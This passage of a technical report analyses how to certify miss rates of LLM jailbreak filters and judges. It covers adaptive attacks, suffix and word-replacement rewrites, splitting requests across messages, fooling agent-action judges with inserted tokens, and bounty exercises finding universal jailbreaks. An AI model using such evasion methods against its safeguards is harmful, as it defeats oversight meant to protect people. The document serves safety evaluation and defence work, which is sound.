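| CRISP, certified at 10% | 2% | 100 | 2% to 87% | at most 7% |

The single-attempt rates come from the full test set, so the ranges are only approximate for these 30 injections. But the measured rates suggest that misses cluster on particular injections. If every injection had the same 37% chance of being missed on every attempt, the miss rate with the MIPROv2 prompt would have exceeded 80% within four attempts. The CRISP result is close to the bottom of its range, as expected if the filter reliably recognised most injections in any of these wordings and failed on a few.

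Thirty injections are too few to establish that a certificate held under an attack it was never meant to cover, although the CRISP figure suggests it did. The 7% rate is two misses in 30, for which the exact 95% upper limit is 19.5%. To show that the 100-attempt miss rate was below 10%, Jawad and colleagues would have needed 61 injections with no more than two misses.

The CRISP prompt also blocks 42% of harmless inputs, compared with 12% for MIPROv2 and 10% for GEPA. A filter that blocks more of everything will withstand more attack attempts, so testing whether certification itself helps would require comparing prompts with similar false-alarm rates.

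### Developers' system cards

Developers publish system cards, or model cards, describing the tests they ran on a new model. Several recent ones include both fixed and adaptive tests, but most of the rates they give measure the model's behaviour rather than a filter's miss rate.

The jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses attackers who adapt over the course of a conversation, but OpenAI ran it on the model without the classifiers that protect the product. On known prompt injections, the largest GPT-5.6 model scored 1.000 in one test and 0.910 in a harder one (higher is better). In August OpenAI added a test with an automated attacker that learns new strategies. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes retesting old jailbreaks and running new rounds of automated attacks, which at least keeps evidence about known attacks separate from evidence about new ones.

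xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful queries, and 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the configuration, when users add jailbreaks. The company's earlier description of this kind of test, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), has jailbreaks added to the same set of queries and another model grading the replies. A small rise in such a test is reassuring about those jailbreaks. It doesn't tell an auditor what would happen if the attacker could keep revising them.

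Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 comes closest to what an auditor would want, because it has separate sections on how much harmful cyber activity the safeguards cover and how robust they are. Its executive summary says that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but gives no miss rate for either kind of test. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern similar to that in the defence papers. Across 7,826 harmful aims, three Anthropic models resisted nearly all static disguises, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

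### From attack success to misses

None of these attack success rates can be used as k/m in a certificate. For a single prompt, an attack succeeds only if the filter allows the prompt and the model complies, but a prompt that the filter allows is a miss even if the model refuses it.

A filter's miss rate can be very different from the rate at which the model behind it complies. On the prepared HarmBench prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied with 25.6% when undefended and 8.2% behind Llama Guard. If the model would treat each prompt the same way in both tests, the filter let through the 8.2% of prompts that the model answered, but it might also have let through all or none of the 74.4% that the model would refuse anyway. The filter's miss rate on these prompts could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 83%. An auditor who wants the miss rate has to record the filter's verdicts separately, which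 takes almost no extra work during the test.

An attack can also succeed without being counted as a miss if the attacker spreads the request over several harmless-looking messages and misses are counted one prompt at a time.

A defence's measured benefit also depends on what it is allowed to read while evaluators score it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) held the attack, prompts, defence and judge fixed and changed only the text that filled one internal slot. Depending on that text, the benefit was significant in three of four settings or in none, a problem that a stronger attacker would not have exposed.

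Judges also make errors, and these accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, an attacker who makes 20 attempts at each request will appear to succeed on 18% of requests without ever getting a harmful answer. An attacker who uses the judge's scores to choose the next prompt may also end up favouring prompts whose responses the judge wrongly counts as successes. Success rates still rise under adaptive attack when people check the results by hand. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) verified their attacks manually and broke 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

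Even if every response were judged correctly, the auditor would have no distribution to certify, because researchers chose the attack programs in these papers rather than drawing them at random from a product's users. X-Teaming's 39.9% success rate against Llama Guard is probably too high for users who give up after one blocked request, and too low for users who have all copied a working template. The choice of attacker can change the result by more than the sampling error that a confidence interval covers. Against the same filter, model and benchmark, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate was 58 percentage points higher than X-Teaming's.

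## Certifying against a stated set of rewrites

An auditor who doesn't know how users will attack can assume the strongest attacker within stated limits. For each harmful request x, the auditor fixes a set A(x) of permitted rewrites, including x itself, and counts a miss if the filter allows any of them. The set might contain every rewrite that adds up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments a language model reads) to the end of x.

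### The worst-case loss

The loss on one request is

$$\ell_A(f,x)=\max_{y\in A(x)}\mathbf 1[f(y)=\text{allow}],$$

and its average over D is the rewrite-set miss rate, R_A. The loss is still 0 or 1 and, as with the strategic miss rate, i.i.d. base requests give i.i.d. losses as long as the auditor fixes the rule for A beforehand. Catoni's bound therefore applies unchanged, with k now counting the requests that have at least one passing rewrite.

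The rewrites don't have to follow any distribution. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes the same point about a related guarantee for perturbed inputs, where only the original input has to be exchangeable with the calibration data. A user may study the filter's verdicts and try thousands of rewrites of x, and R_A still covers the result if every attempt is in A(x). If users change which requests they start from, D shifts, and the KL inequality applies with R_A in place of R.

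The loss is hard to compute. Finding one rewrite that passes the filter proves that the loss is 1, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that it is 0. For that, the auditor needs a verifier, a procedure for proving that no rewrite in A(x) passes. As Zargarbashi and colleagues put it, verifiers are usually sound but not complete. Their proofs are correct, but they can fail to find a proof even when no rewrite passes.

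Suppose the developer finalized the filter before an audit of 2,000 base requests. The filter misses 20 in their original wording, and an attack program finds passing rewrites for another 60. The verifier proves that 1,800 requests have no passing rewrite, which leaves 120 undecided.

| What the auditor counts | Count | Exact 95% limit | Catoni, best λ | Valid for R_A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in the original wording | 20 | 1.45% | 1.65% | No |
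| Requests with a known passing rewrite | 80 | 4.8% | 5.2% | No |
| Known and undecided requests | 200 | 11.2% | 11.7% | Yes |

The 4.8% is a valid limit on how often this attack program succeeds. For a limit on R_A, we have to count the 120 undecided requests as misses. Auditing more requests would lower that limit only towards 10%, whereas a better verifier could bring it close to 4.8%. If the developer had trained the filter on these requests with the 80-bit adapter from the earlier example, the free-λ limit would be about 20%.

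If A(x) is a short list, such as the 500 published templates, the auditor can run the filter on every rewrite in it. For 2,000 requests, this takes a million filter runs and leaves no request undecided. The auditor can't do this for arbitrary suffixes, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this enumeration by changing the filter. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs an ordinary filter on the received prompt and on each version with 1 to d tokens erased from the end. It blocks the prompt if that filter blocks any of these. If an attacker appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the checked prompts is the original request. So whenever the ordinary filter blocks the original request, erase-and-check blocks that request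 with any suffix of up to d tokens.

R_A for the whole procedure is therefore at most the inner filter's ordinary miss rate. If the inner filter misses 20 of 2,000 plain requests, the auditor can certify, without testing any adversarial prompts, that at most 1.45% of harmful requests can get through with any suffix of up to d tokens.

Kumar and colleagues report certified detection of 92% of harmful prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the inner filter, and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier they trained for the task. These are observed rates on a public collection. The DistilBERT figure comes from 120 test prompts, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 2.5% even if those prompts were a random sample.

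The number of filter runs needed depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a received prompt of 50 tokens, covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 runs. Covering one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt takes 811, and covering six tokens scattered anywhere takes about 18 million. With DistilBERT on one GPU, Kumar and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

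More checks also mean more chances to block a harmless prompt. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure blocked about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. When the contiguous run of added tokens could be anywhere in the prompt, that rate rose faster with Llama 2 than with DistilBERT. This is probably because DistilBERT's training data included harmless prompts with parts erased.

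The guarantee doesn't cover suffixes of d + 1 tokens. It also doesn't cover replacing a single word, because erasing tokens can't restore the original word. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested fluent public jailbreaks with no separable suffix. On average, the attacks succeeded 13.2% of the time at every erasure depth, compared with 13.3% with no defence.

### Voting over altered copies

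Randomised smoothing can certify a filter against word replacements. It makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the filter on each and takes a majority vote. A small rewrite affects only some of the copies, so it cannot change the result if the majority is large enough.

Suppose a prompt has N tokens and each copy shows the filter a random s of them. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a copy contains none of the replacements with probability

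$$q=\binom{N-r}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}.$$

Those copies are the same for the original and the rewrite. In the worst case, the filter allows all of the rewrite's other copies. If it blocks a share p of the original's copies, it blocks at least p − (1 − q) of the rewrite's, which is still a majority if p > 3/2 − q.

The auditor has to estimate p from a finite number of votes. The table shows how many votes are needed for a 50-token prompt with five tokens visible per copy, if the filter blocks every sampled copy.

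| Tokens replaced | Copies without a replacement, q | p must exceed | Unanimous votes needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 10 |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 14 |
| 3 | 72% | 78% | 28 |
| 6 | 51% | 98.7% | 547 |

No number of votes can certify seven replacements, because q falls below one half. Pratap and colleagues report that certifying any majority with a two-sided 95% interval takes at least six copies.

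At 99.9% confidence per request, an audit of 2,000 requests could contain two false proofs on average. For a 99% chance that all 2,000 proofs are correct, the auditor would need 966 unanimous votes per request for six replacements, or 1.9 million filter runs in total. The remaining 1% chance of a false proof counts toward the permitted 5% error, leaving 4% for the draw of the sample. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, so a product that uses only a few copies may decide differently when the majority is narrow.

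The filter must also recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work with such fragments in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, and used 100,000 copies per certificate. The model scored 34% on a general knowledge test with four answer options when a tenth of the tokens were visible, and 68% when seven-tenths were.

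Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens in each copy, but a single replaced token then appears in 70% of the copies and could change the outcome of the vote by itself. Their theorem requires the winning share of the vote to exceed the losing share by 1 − 2q, but their proof gives 2 − 2q. Under the corrected condition, this setting can't certify even one replacement, so the certified radii they report for it don't hold.

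SmoothLLM, described in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), alters random characters in the prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), Kumarappan and Mehrotra find that attack success declines gradually as more characters change, so they assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε.

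Suppose 80% of copies have at least k changed characters, and the defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least five of ten copies. Under the original assumption, the defence succeeds with probability 99.4%, but with ε = 25% the guarantee drops to 83.4%. Because ε comes from attacks researchers have already observed, the new certificate is more realistic but doesn't cover every member of a stated set. On the fluent jailbreaks Pratap and colleagues collected, average attack success was slightly higher with SmoothLLM (15.2%) than without it.

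*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses smoothing to certify a harmful-or-harmless verdict against changes to an image, but not to the accompanying text.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation without any new training by calibrating a faster test to replace the full vote. In their main image experiment, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 1,950 model runs per image, and the faster test approved 56% with one run per image. The guarantee is weaker, because up to 5% of inputs may be approved even though a perturbation has changed the verdict. That limit is an average over calibration samples, so the rate for any one sample may be higher. If a developer calibrated the test on harmful requests and blocked everything it didn't approve, the average miss rate under attack could be up to five percentage points above the ordinary miss rate, which is too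 much for a filter with a 1% target.

### Checking regions inside the classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, verify a different kind of set. A typical guardrail classifier turns a prompt into d numbers, called the prompt's internal representation, and its final layer computes a score from them. Kezins and colleagues draw a box around the representations of known harmful prompts and check whether the final layer flags every point in the box.

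This takes one short calculation. If the final layer has weights wᵢ and a constant b, and the box allows coordinate i to range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest possible score before the final rescaling is

$$z_{\min}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i)+b .$$

With weights 2 and −1, b = 0, and ranges of 1 to 3 and 0 to 1.5, the minimum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this into a score of 0.62. The filter therefore blocks every point in the box if the blocking threshold is 0.48, but lets at least the lowest-scoring point through if the threshold is 0.80.

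Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on toxic text. Every box configuration failed. But some of the harmful prompts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds, and any box around such a prompt has to fail. The result therefore confirms that the classifiers miss some harmful prompts but provides little evidence about the space between the prompts.

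They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the representations and calculated how much of each distribution scored above the threshold: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a much lower threshold, but it then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts. Llama caught all 100 harmful test prompts at the threshold that gave 80%, so that figure may partly reflect a poor fit.

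Neither calculation bounds R_A for a set of texts. The check skips the encoder, the much larger part of the network that turns text into the representation, so nobody knows which prompts the encoder maps into the box. The guarantee doesn't cover rewrites whose representations fall outside the box. To use a box in a miss-rate certificate, an auditor would have to prove that the encoder maps every rewrite in A(x) into it.

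### The robustness margin

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, separates a filter's ordinary miss rate from the increase an attacker can cause. An AI agent takes up to H actions, such as sending emails or transferring money, and a judge allows or blocks each one. Ray writes the judge's miss rate as β, but this report uses β for the chance of a wrong certificate, so the miss rate is written as R here.

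The attacker knows the judge's scoring function and threshold, and may change what the judge reads by a distance of at most ρ, for example by inserting ρ tokens into a tool's output. The action and its correct label stay the same. The robustness margin η(ρ) is the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause at a given threshold, and η̄(ρ) is the largest value of η(ρ) over all thresholds. If the filter is fixed and A(x) is the set of all changes within ρ, then R + η(ρ) = R_A.

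The theorem assumes one yes/no policy and a judge that acts before each action takes effect. It also assumes that the harmful actions used for calibration are exchangeable with the harmful actions proposed later, apart from the attacker's changes. The developer chooses a threshold so that the average miss rate is at most δ/H per step, where δ is the permitted chance of an unsafe episode. Under attack,

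$$\Pr[\text{unsafe episode}]\;\le\;\min\{1,\;\delta+H\bar\eta(\rho)\}.$$

The proof adds the margin to the miss rate at each step and then sums over the H steps. It does not require the steps to be independent. However, the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, whereas the usual certificate holds with 95% confidence.

For a fixed threshold, Ray also calculates the risk exactly in one case. If every step is harmful, the outcomes are independent and the attacker achieves the full margin each time, the chance of at least one miss is

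$$1-\big(1-\min\{1,\;R+\eta(\rho)\}\big)^H .$$

| Harmful steps, H | R = 1%, no attack | R = 1%, η = 2% | R = 1%, η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 91% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | almost 100% |

A margin of 20% is plausible. Ray added one fixed 16-token text to 35 harmful items, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. These figures are only lower bounds on η at the threshold tested, since a better attack might raise the miss rate further.

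A developer who has a proven upper limit on η̄ can compensate by calibrating to δ/H − η̄. For δ = 5% and ten steps, δ/H is 0.5% per step, so an η̄ limit of 0.3% leaves a target of 0.2%. Ray's calibration method then needs 499 harmful examples, even with no misses. If the limit is 0.5% or more, this method can't restore the guarantee.

Small samples cause problems even without an attacker. In Ray's calibration test, every judge had to block everything to meet a 5% target. Splitting the 35 harmful items in half left at most 18 for calibration, and with 18 examples the method can't certify a miss rate below 1/19, or 5.3%.

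Exchangeability is also doubtful once the judge's decisions affect what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without one of the judges. The attack succeeded only without the judge in 34 tasks, but only with the judge in five.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial loss

PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial loss matter when the developer uses the audit data to choose the filter. These bounds differ in what they average over. Those in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) average over both the classifiers in the posterior and randomly sampled perturbations of each input. One version samples a single perturbation per input, while a stricter version samples n and counts an error if the classifier gets any of them wrong.

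Viallard and colleagues prove that both error rates are at most the true worst-case rate, R_A, so an upper bound on either rate isn't an upper bound on R_A. The single-perturbation rate falls below R_A by at most the total variation distance between sampled and worst-case inputs, but calculating that distance would require the worst-case inputs.

Their bound for this version is the Seeger–Langford bound with m + 1 in place of ξ(m). m counts only the original inputs, so making 100 rewrites of each request doesn't enlarge the sample.

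Their experiments also show why the result of a search can't be treated as the worst case. On images of the digits 1 and 7, an undefended classifier made errors on 26.3% of sampled perturbations but on only 24.5% of images under the attack used to represent the worst case. The true maximum error over the same perturbations could not be lower than their average. After training against the attack, the error on sampled perturbations fell to 2.1%, with a bound of 6.5%.

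*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) instead bounds the average of each filter's worst-case loss over the posterior. This covers an attacker who knows which filter the product has drawn. Suppose a product picks one of two filters at random for each request, and every request has one rewrite that passes only the first filter and another that passes only the second. An attacker who must choose a rewrite before the draw succeeds half the time, and one who knows the draw always succeeds. Each filter's worst-case loss is 100%, so the average is also 100%, and an upper bound on it holds against both attackers.

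*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) averages over random noise in a network's weights, then uses the margin between class scores to apply the result to a single network. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) combines PAC-Bayes with smoothing and bounds the error on the worst-classified class, which is closer to a miss rate than overall error is. An auditor with verified losses for a single filter can put them directly into Catoni's bound, without these specialized versions.

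### Where the set should end

The main objection to this approach is that there is no agreed boundary for which rewordings preserve a request's meaning. Kezins and colleagues call defining a workable, meaningful neighbourhood in token space an open problem. A translation can keep a request's meaning without sharing any of its words, and adding a few words can make a harmful request harmless.

A set defined by a token count leaves out many harmful rewrites and includes harmless ones. Suppose a user writes "Explain why a model should refuse this" and then pastes in a harmful request. If erase-and-check covers insertions at the start of a prompt, it has to block this question, because erasing the added words leaves a request that the inner filter blocks. Enlarging the set to catch more attacks also blocks more questions of this kind.

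A claim about a stated set of rewrites can be checked even if the set doesn't capture meaning. "At most 1.45% of harmful requests from D can get through with up to 20 tokens added at the end" is precise enough for a second auditor to test. It also covers a real attack. Kumar and colleagues cite an automated method that found 20-token suffixes with success rates of up to 84%, even on models whose internals the attacker couldn't see.

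The certificate is valid for the stated set of rewrites, but a customer usually wants the miss rate on all harmful requests. Rewrites outside the set raise the limit on the miss rate in the same way as a minority of users who adapt. If 5% of harmful requests use them, the limit rises from 1.45% to 6.4%. The audit doesn't measure that share, and attackers have good reason to use rewrites that the certificate leaves out.

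Auditors can extend the set with lists of rewrites they can check in full. For example, translating 2,000 requests into 20 languages with a named program adds 40,000 filter runs, and the certificate then covers exactly those translations.

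## Sampling attackers instead of prompts

An auditor can also draw attackers at random from a defined population and let them write anything. Each attacker gets the same access, time and number of attempts, and the auditor records only whether each one gets a harmful request past the filter.

### One outcome per attacker

Call the population U and the budget b. The attacker-level miss rate is

$$R_{\text{att}}(b)=\Pr_{a\sim U}\big[\text{attacker }a\text{ gets a harmful request past }f\text{ within budget }b\big].$$

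An attacker may send hundreds of prompts, choosing each one after seeing the filter's verdict on the last. Those prompts are neither independent nor exchangeable, but the auditor records only whether the attacker succeeded. If the attackers are drawn independently and work separately against the same filter, the number who succeed is binomial, and the exact held-out limit applies with m as the number of attackers.

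If none of 60 attackers succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the share of attackers from U who would succeed within b is 4.9%. If one succeeds, the limit is 7.7%. The certificate doesn't limit the share of harmful requests that get through, because an attacker who finds a way past the filter can use it thousands of times.

Now suppose the 60 attackers belong to 12 teams of five who share notes. Once one member finds a way through, the other four will soon know it, so the exercise may contain only 12 independent outcomes. It is safest to count a team as successful if any member succeeds. With no successes among 12 teams, the limit is 22%. The auditor might suspect that teammates shared only a little and that the right count is nearer 60, but can't tell from this exercise, because there were no successes from which to judge how they cluster.

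The filter also has to stay fixed during the exercise. If the developer patches it after each successful attack, one attacker's result changes the next attacker's chances. An auditor who wants to test the patching as part of the product can give each attacker a separate copy that starts from the same state.

Attackers cost far more than prompts. Certifying a limit of 5% takes 59 attackers without a success, and a limit of 1% takes 299.

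### Anthropic's exercises

Anthropic has run several large tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that it trains on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which here means one strategy that gets detailed answers to all, or nearly all, of a list of forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Finding such a strategy is much harder than getting one harmful request past the filter.

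*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. These active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions, and for most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

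If the 183 had been a random sample with equal budgets, no successes would give an upper limit of 1.6%. Even that figure would describe a filter that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which nobody could have sold as a product. One report also did appear to succeed, because a bug let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifier itself had worked, but a certificate for the whole product would have to count it, which would raise the limit to 2.6%.

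In February 2025 Anthropic put a later version online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that shares the paper's title, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic kept the classifiers fixed during the week, as an attacker-level audit requires.

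The 339 are only the people who got past at least one question. In a footnote, Anthropic reports a total of 13,960 users, who together spent more than 10,000 hours. The exact 95% limits depend heavily on which group the auditor counts and what qualifies as success.

| Success means | Successes | Limit if m = 339 | Limit if m = 13,960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing at least one question | 339 | 100% | 2.7% |
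| Passing all eight | 4 | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| Passing all eight with a universal jailbreak | 1 | 1.4% | 0.03% |

Neither group is a good population to sample from. Most of the 13,960 were probably only curious, since they spent an average of about 45 minutes each. The 339 qualified by beating the filter once, so a better filter would have produced a smaller and more skilled group. An auditor has to define the population before the exercise, using a criterion that doesn't depend on the result. The number of attackers is also uncertain, because HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the four winners as teams, and one of them was a pair.

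*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems, including its own version of the 2025 design. The paper classifies a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
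| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single classifier reading both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production version has the best figures, but they are weak evidence that it is the hardest to break. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage version's rate, they would produce one or none almost half the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, but they aren't, because one tester sends thousands of them. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000.

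An attacker-level certificate needs a rate per attacker, not per query. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, but the upper limit on the share of attackers who find a high-risk jailbreak depends on how many independent people did the testing. If there were 60, and one of them found the high-risk jailbreak, the limit would be 7.7%. If there were 12, it would be 34%.

Anthropic also runs a continuing bounty on its deployed filters. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the bounty as a way to find universal jailbreaks and collect reports of ones that are already public. The results are useful for repairing a filter, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate unless someone also counts the attackers who tried and failed.

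### Tuning the filter on the same exercise

Developers run these exercises largely to improve the filter. If they use the results to choose the final filter, they can use Catoni's bound, with m as the number of attackers and r(Q) as the share who succeed. The table uses the bound's no-miss form, which developers have to commit to in advance.

| Filter that no attacker beats | KL divergence | Limit, 60 attackers | Limit, 12 teams |
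|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the exercise | 0 | 4.9% | 22% |
| Chosen from 20 versions | 3.0 nats | 9.5% | 39% |
| Trained 80-bit adapter | 63.1 nats | 67% | 99.6% |

For the choice among 20 versions, the exact limit with a Bonferroni correction is also 9.5% and needs no such commitment. For the adapter, the KL term is far too large for the bound to be useful at this sample size. A developer who has retrained the filter would do much better to recruit 60 new attackers, because the filter is then fixed before they are sampled. If they all fail, the limit returns to 4.9%.

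Sampling attackers has a further difficulty that sampling prompts doesn't, because r(Q) has to be the share of attackers who beat the *chosen* filter, and the developer cannot find this by replaying prompts that people wrote against an earlier one. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of their testers' prompts. The attack success rate was 14% for a model with only its ordinary refusal training, 0.5% with the classifiers the testers had faced, and lower still with improved classifiers. They warn that the last rate may not be representative, because nobody had been trying to beat the improved classifiers.

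The attackers would therefore have to try again, and human attackers remember what they learned in the first round. Automated attackers can start afresh against every version. But 60 runs of one program sample only that program's behaviour, so the certificate would cover the program rather than a population of attackers.

### Who attacks, and with what budget

Volunteers are not a random sample of the people a filter has to stop. For the first bounty, Anthropic had a language model grade applicants from 1 to 5 on effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. Selecting for skill should make the test harder for the filter to pass. Screening for ethics is sensible before giving people access to a weapons test, but it excludes the people the certificate is meant to cover.

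No calculation on the sample can fix this, but the auditor can argue that the testers are at least as dangerous as the real attackers, so that a limit for the testers also holds for the attackers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They assume that the attackers of concern are novices with less than $30,000, and require testers who are more competent on average, have at least the same resources and information, and hold no shares in the developer.

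It isn't quite enough for testers to be more skilled than real attackers on average, because they could still succeed less often. This could happen if the testers are uniformly competent, while 95 of every 100 real attackers are hopeless and five are experts who always succeed. If 2% of real attackers are more capable than any the testers represent, a limit of 4.9% rises to 6.8%, by the same formula as for a minority of users who adapt.

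The two-stage version shows how much the choice of population matters. No one in the bounty found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The attackers' budgets matter as much. The one universal jailbreak for the single-classifier system took 100 hours to find, nearly four times what the average tester spent in the first bounty. An exercise that stopped everyone at 26 hours would probably have recorded no success, and its certificate would have been correct only for attackers who spend up to 26 hours. The terms of payment also limit effort. Sharma and colleagues note that their testers earned the reward for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

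The UK AI Security Institute measures the budget directly by recording how long its experts take to break each model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and that the institute eventually broke every system it tested. On a single model, Davies and colleagues took about 5 hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break those against other kinds of harm, so a certificate for one kind of harm can't be used for another.

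With testers this good and a budget of one working day, the attacker-level miss rate could be close to 100%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers also had direct access to the classifiers' scores, which ordinary users lack. I think the 7 hours is a fair measure of progress between models but a poor estimate of how long a novice would need.

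Attackers' skill also improves with time, so a certificate needs a date. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, testers in one bounty on a biology filter spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anvil, an automated attacker that Anthropic built on Claude and announced in November 2026, found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biology settings and tied with them in the other. In cybersecurity it broke through in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In February, UK AISI had announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks. A limit from an exercise with unaided humans is little guide to how attackers with tools like these will perform.

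### When one attacker publishes

Even a perfectly random sample of attackers bounds the success rate only for attackers who work alone. If attackers try independently and each has a 4.9% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds passes one half at the 14th attacker. If the first to succeed posts the jailbreak, later attackers can reuse it, so their outcomes all depend on that first success.

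To rule this out, the exercise would need more testers than there are attackers. Certifying with confidence 1 − β that there is at least an even chance that none of N attackers succeeds takes about N·ln(1/β)/ln 2 testers, all of whom must fail. At 95% confidence that is 4.3N, or 4,322 testers for a population of 1,000.

Sharing jailbreaks during the exercise can also make the attackers' results dependent. In the February 2025 demonstration, all four successes came in the last two of seven days. If the four had been independent and equally likely on any day, the chance of this would have been under 1%. Copying could explain the timing, but so could the time it takes to clear eight levels and the cash prizes, which Anthropic announced only on the third day. An auditor would have to ask the winners how they found their jailbreaks. If a jailbreak does leak midway, only the attackers who had finished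 by then still count as independent.

### From attacker effort to risk

Someone will probably get through eventually, so a developer may do better to ask how much harm would follow. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes that definition from a UK defence standard and distinguishes cases that rest on a model's inability to do harm from those that rest on its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues work out an example of a case that rests on safeguards.

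Each tester in the evaluation gets the same set of harmful requests and may attempt them in any order. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after each hour of trying. The developer adds time for the account bans a real attacker would suffer, then combines the curves into a distribution for Eᵣ, the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

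That time delays the attacker's project. If the work up to the r-th request takes tᵣ hours with an unguarded model, the chance of success after a given amount of time shifts according to

$$p_{\text{guarded}}(t_r+E_r)=p_{\text{unguarded}}(t_r).$$

Expected yearly harm is then the number of attempts, times the harm per success, times the average of p over the hours attackers are willing to spend.

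Suppose there are 50 attempts a year. With an unguarded model, a project has a 10% chance of success after 200 hours of work and 40 harmful requests, and no chance before that. The testers need five hours per request, so the safeguards add 200 hours for the 40 requests. Suppose also that 30% of attackers would spend 200 hours, 5% would spend 400, and 2% would spend the 600 hours needed without any AI.

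| Situation | Hours needed | Successes per year | Increase due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 600 | 0.10 | – |
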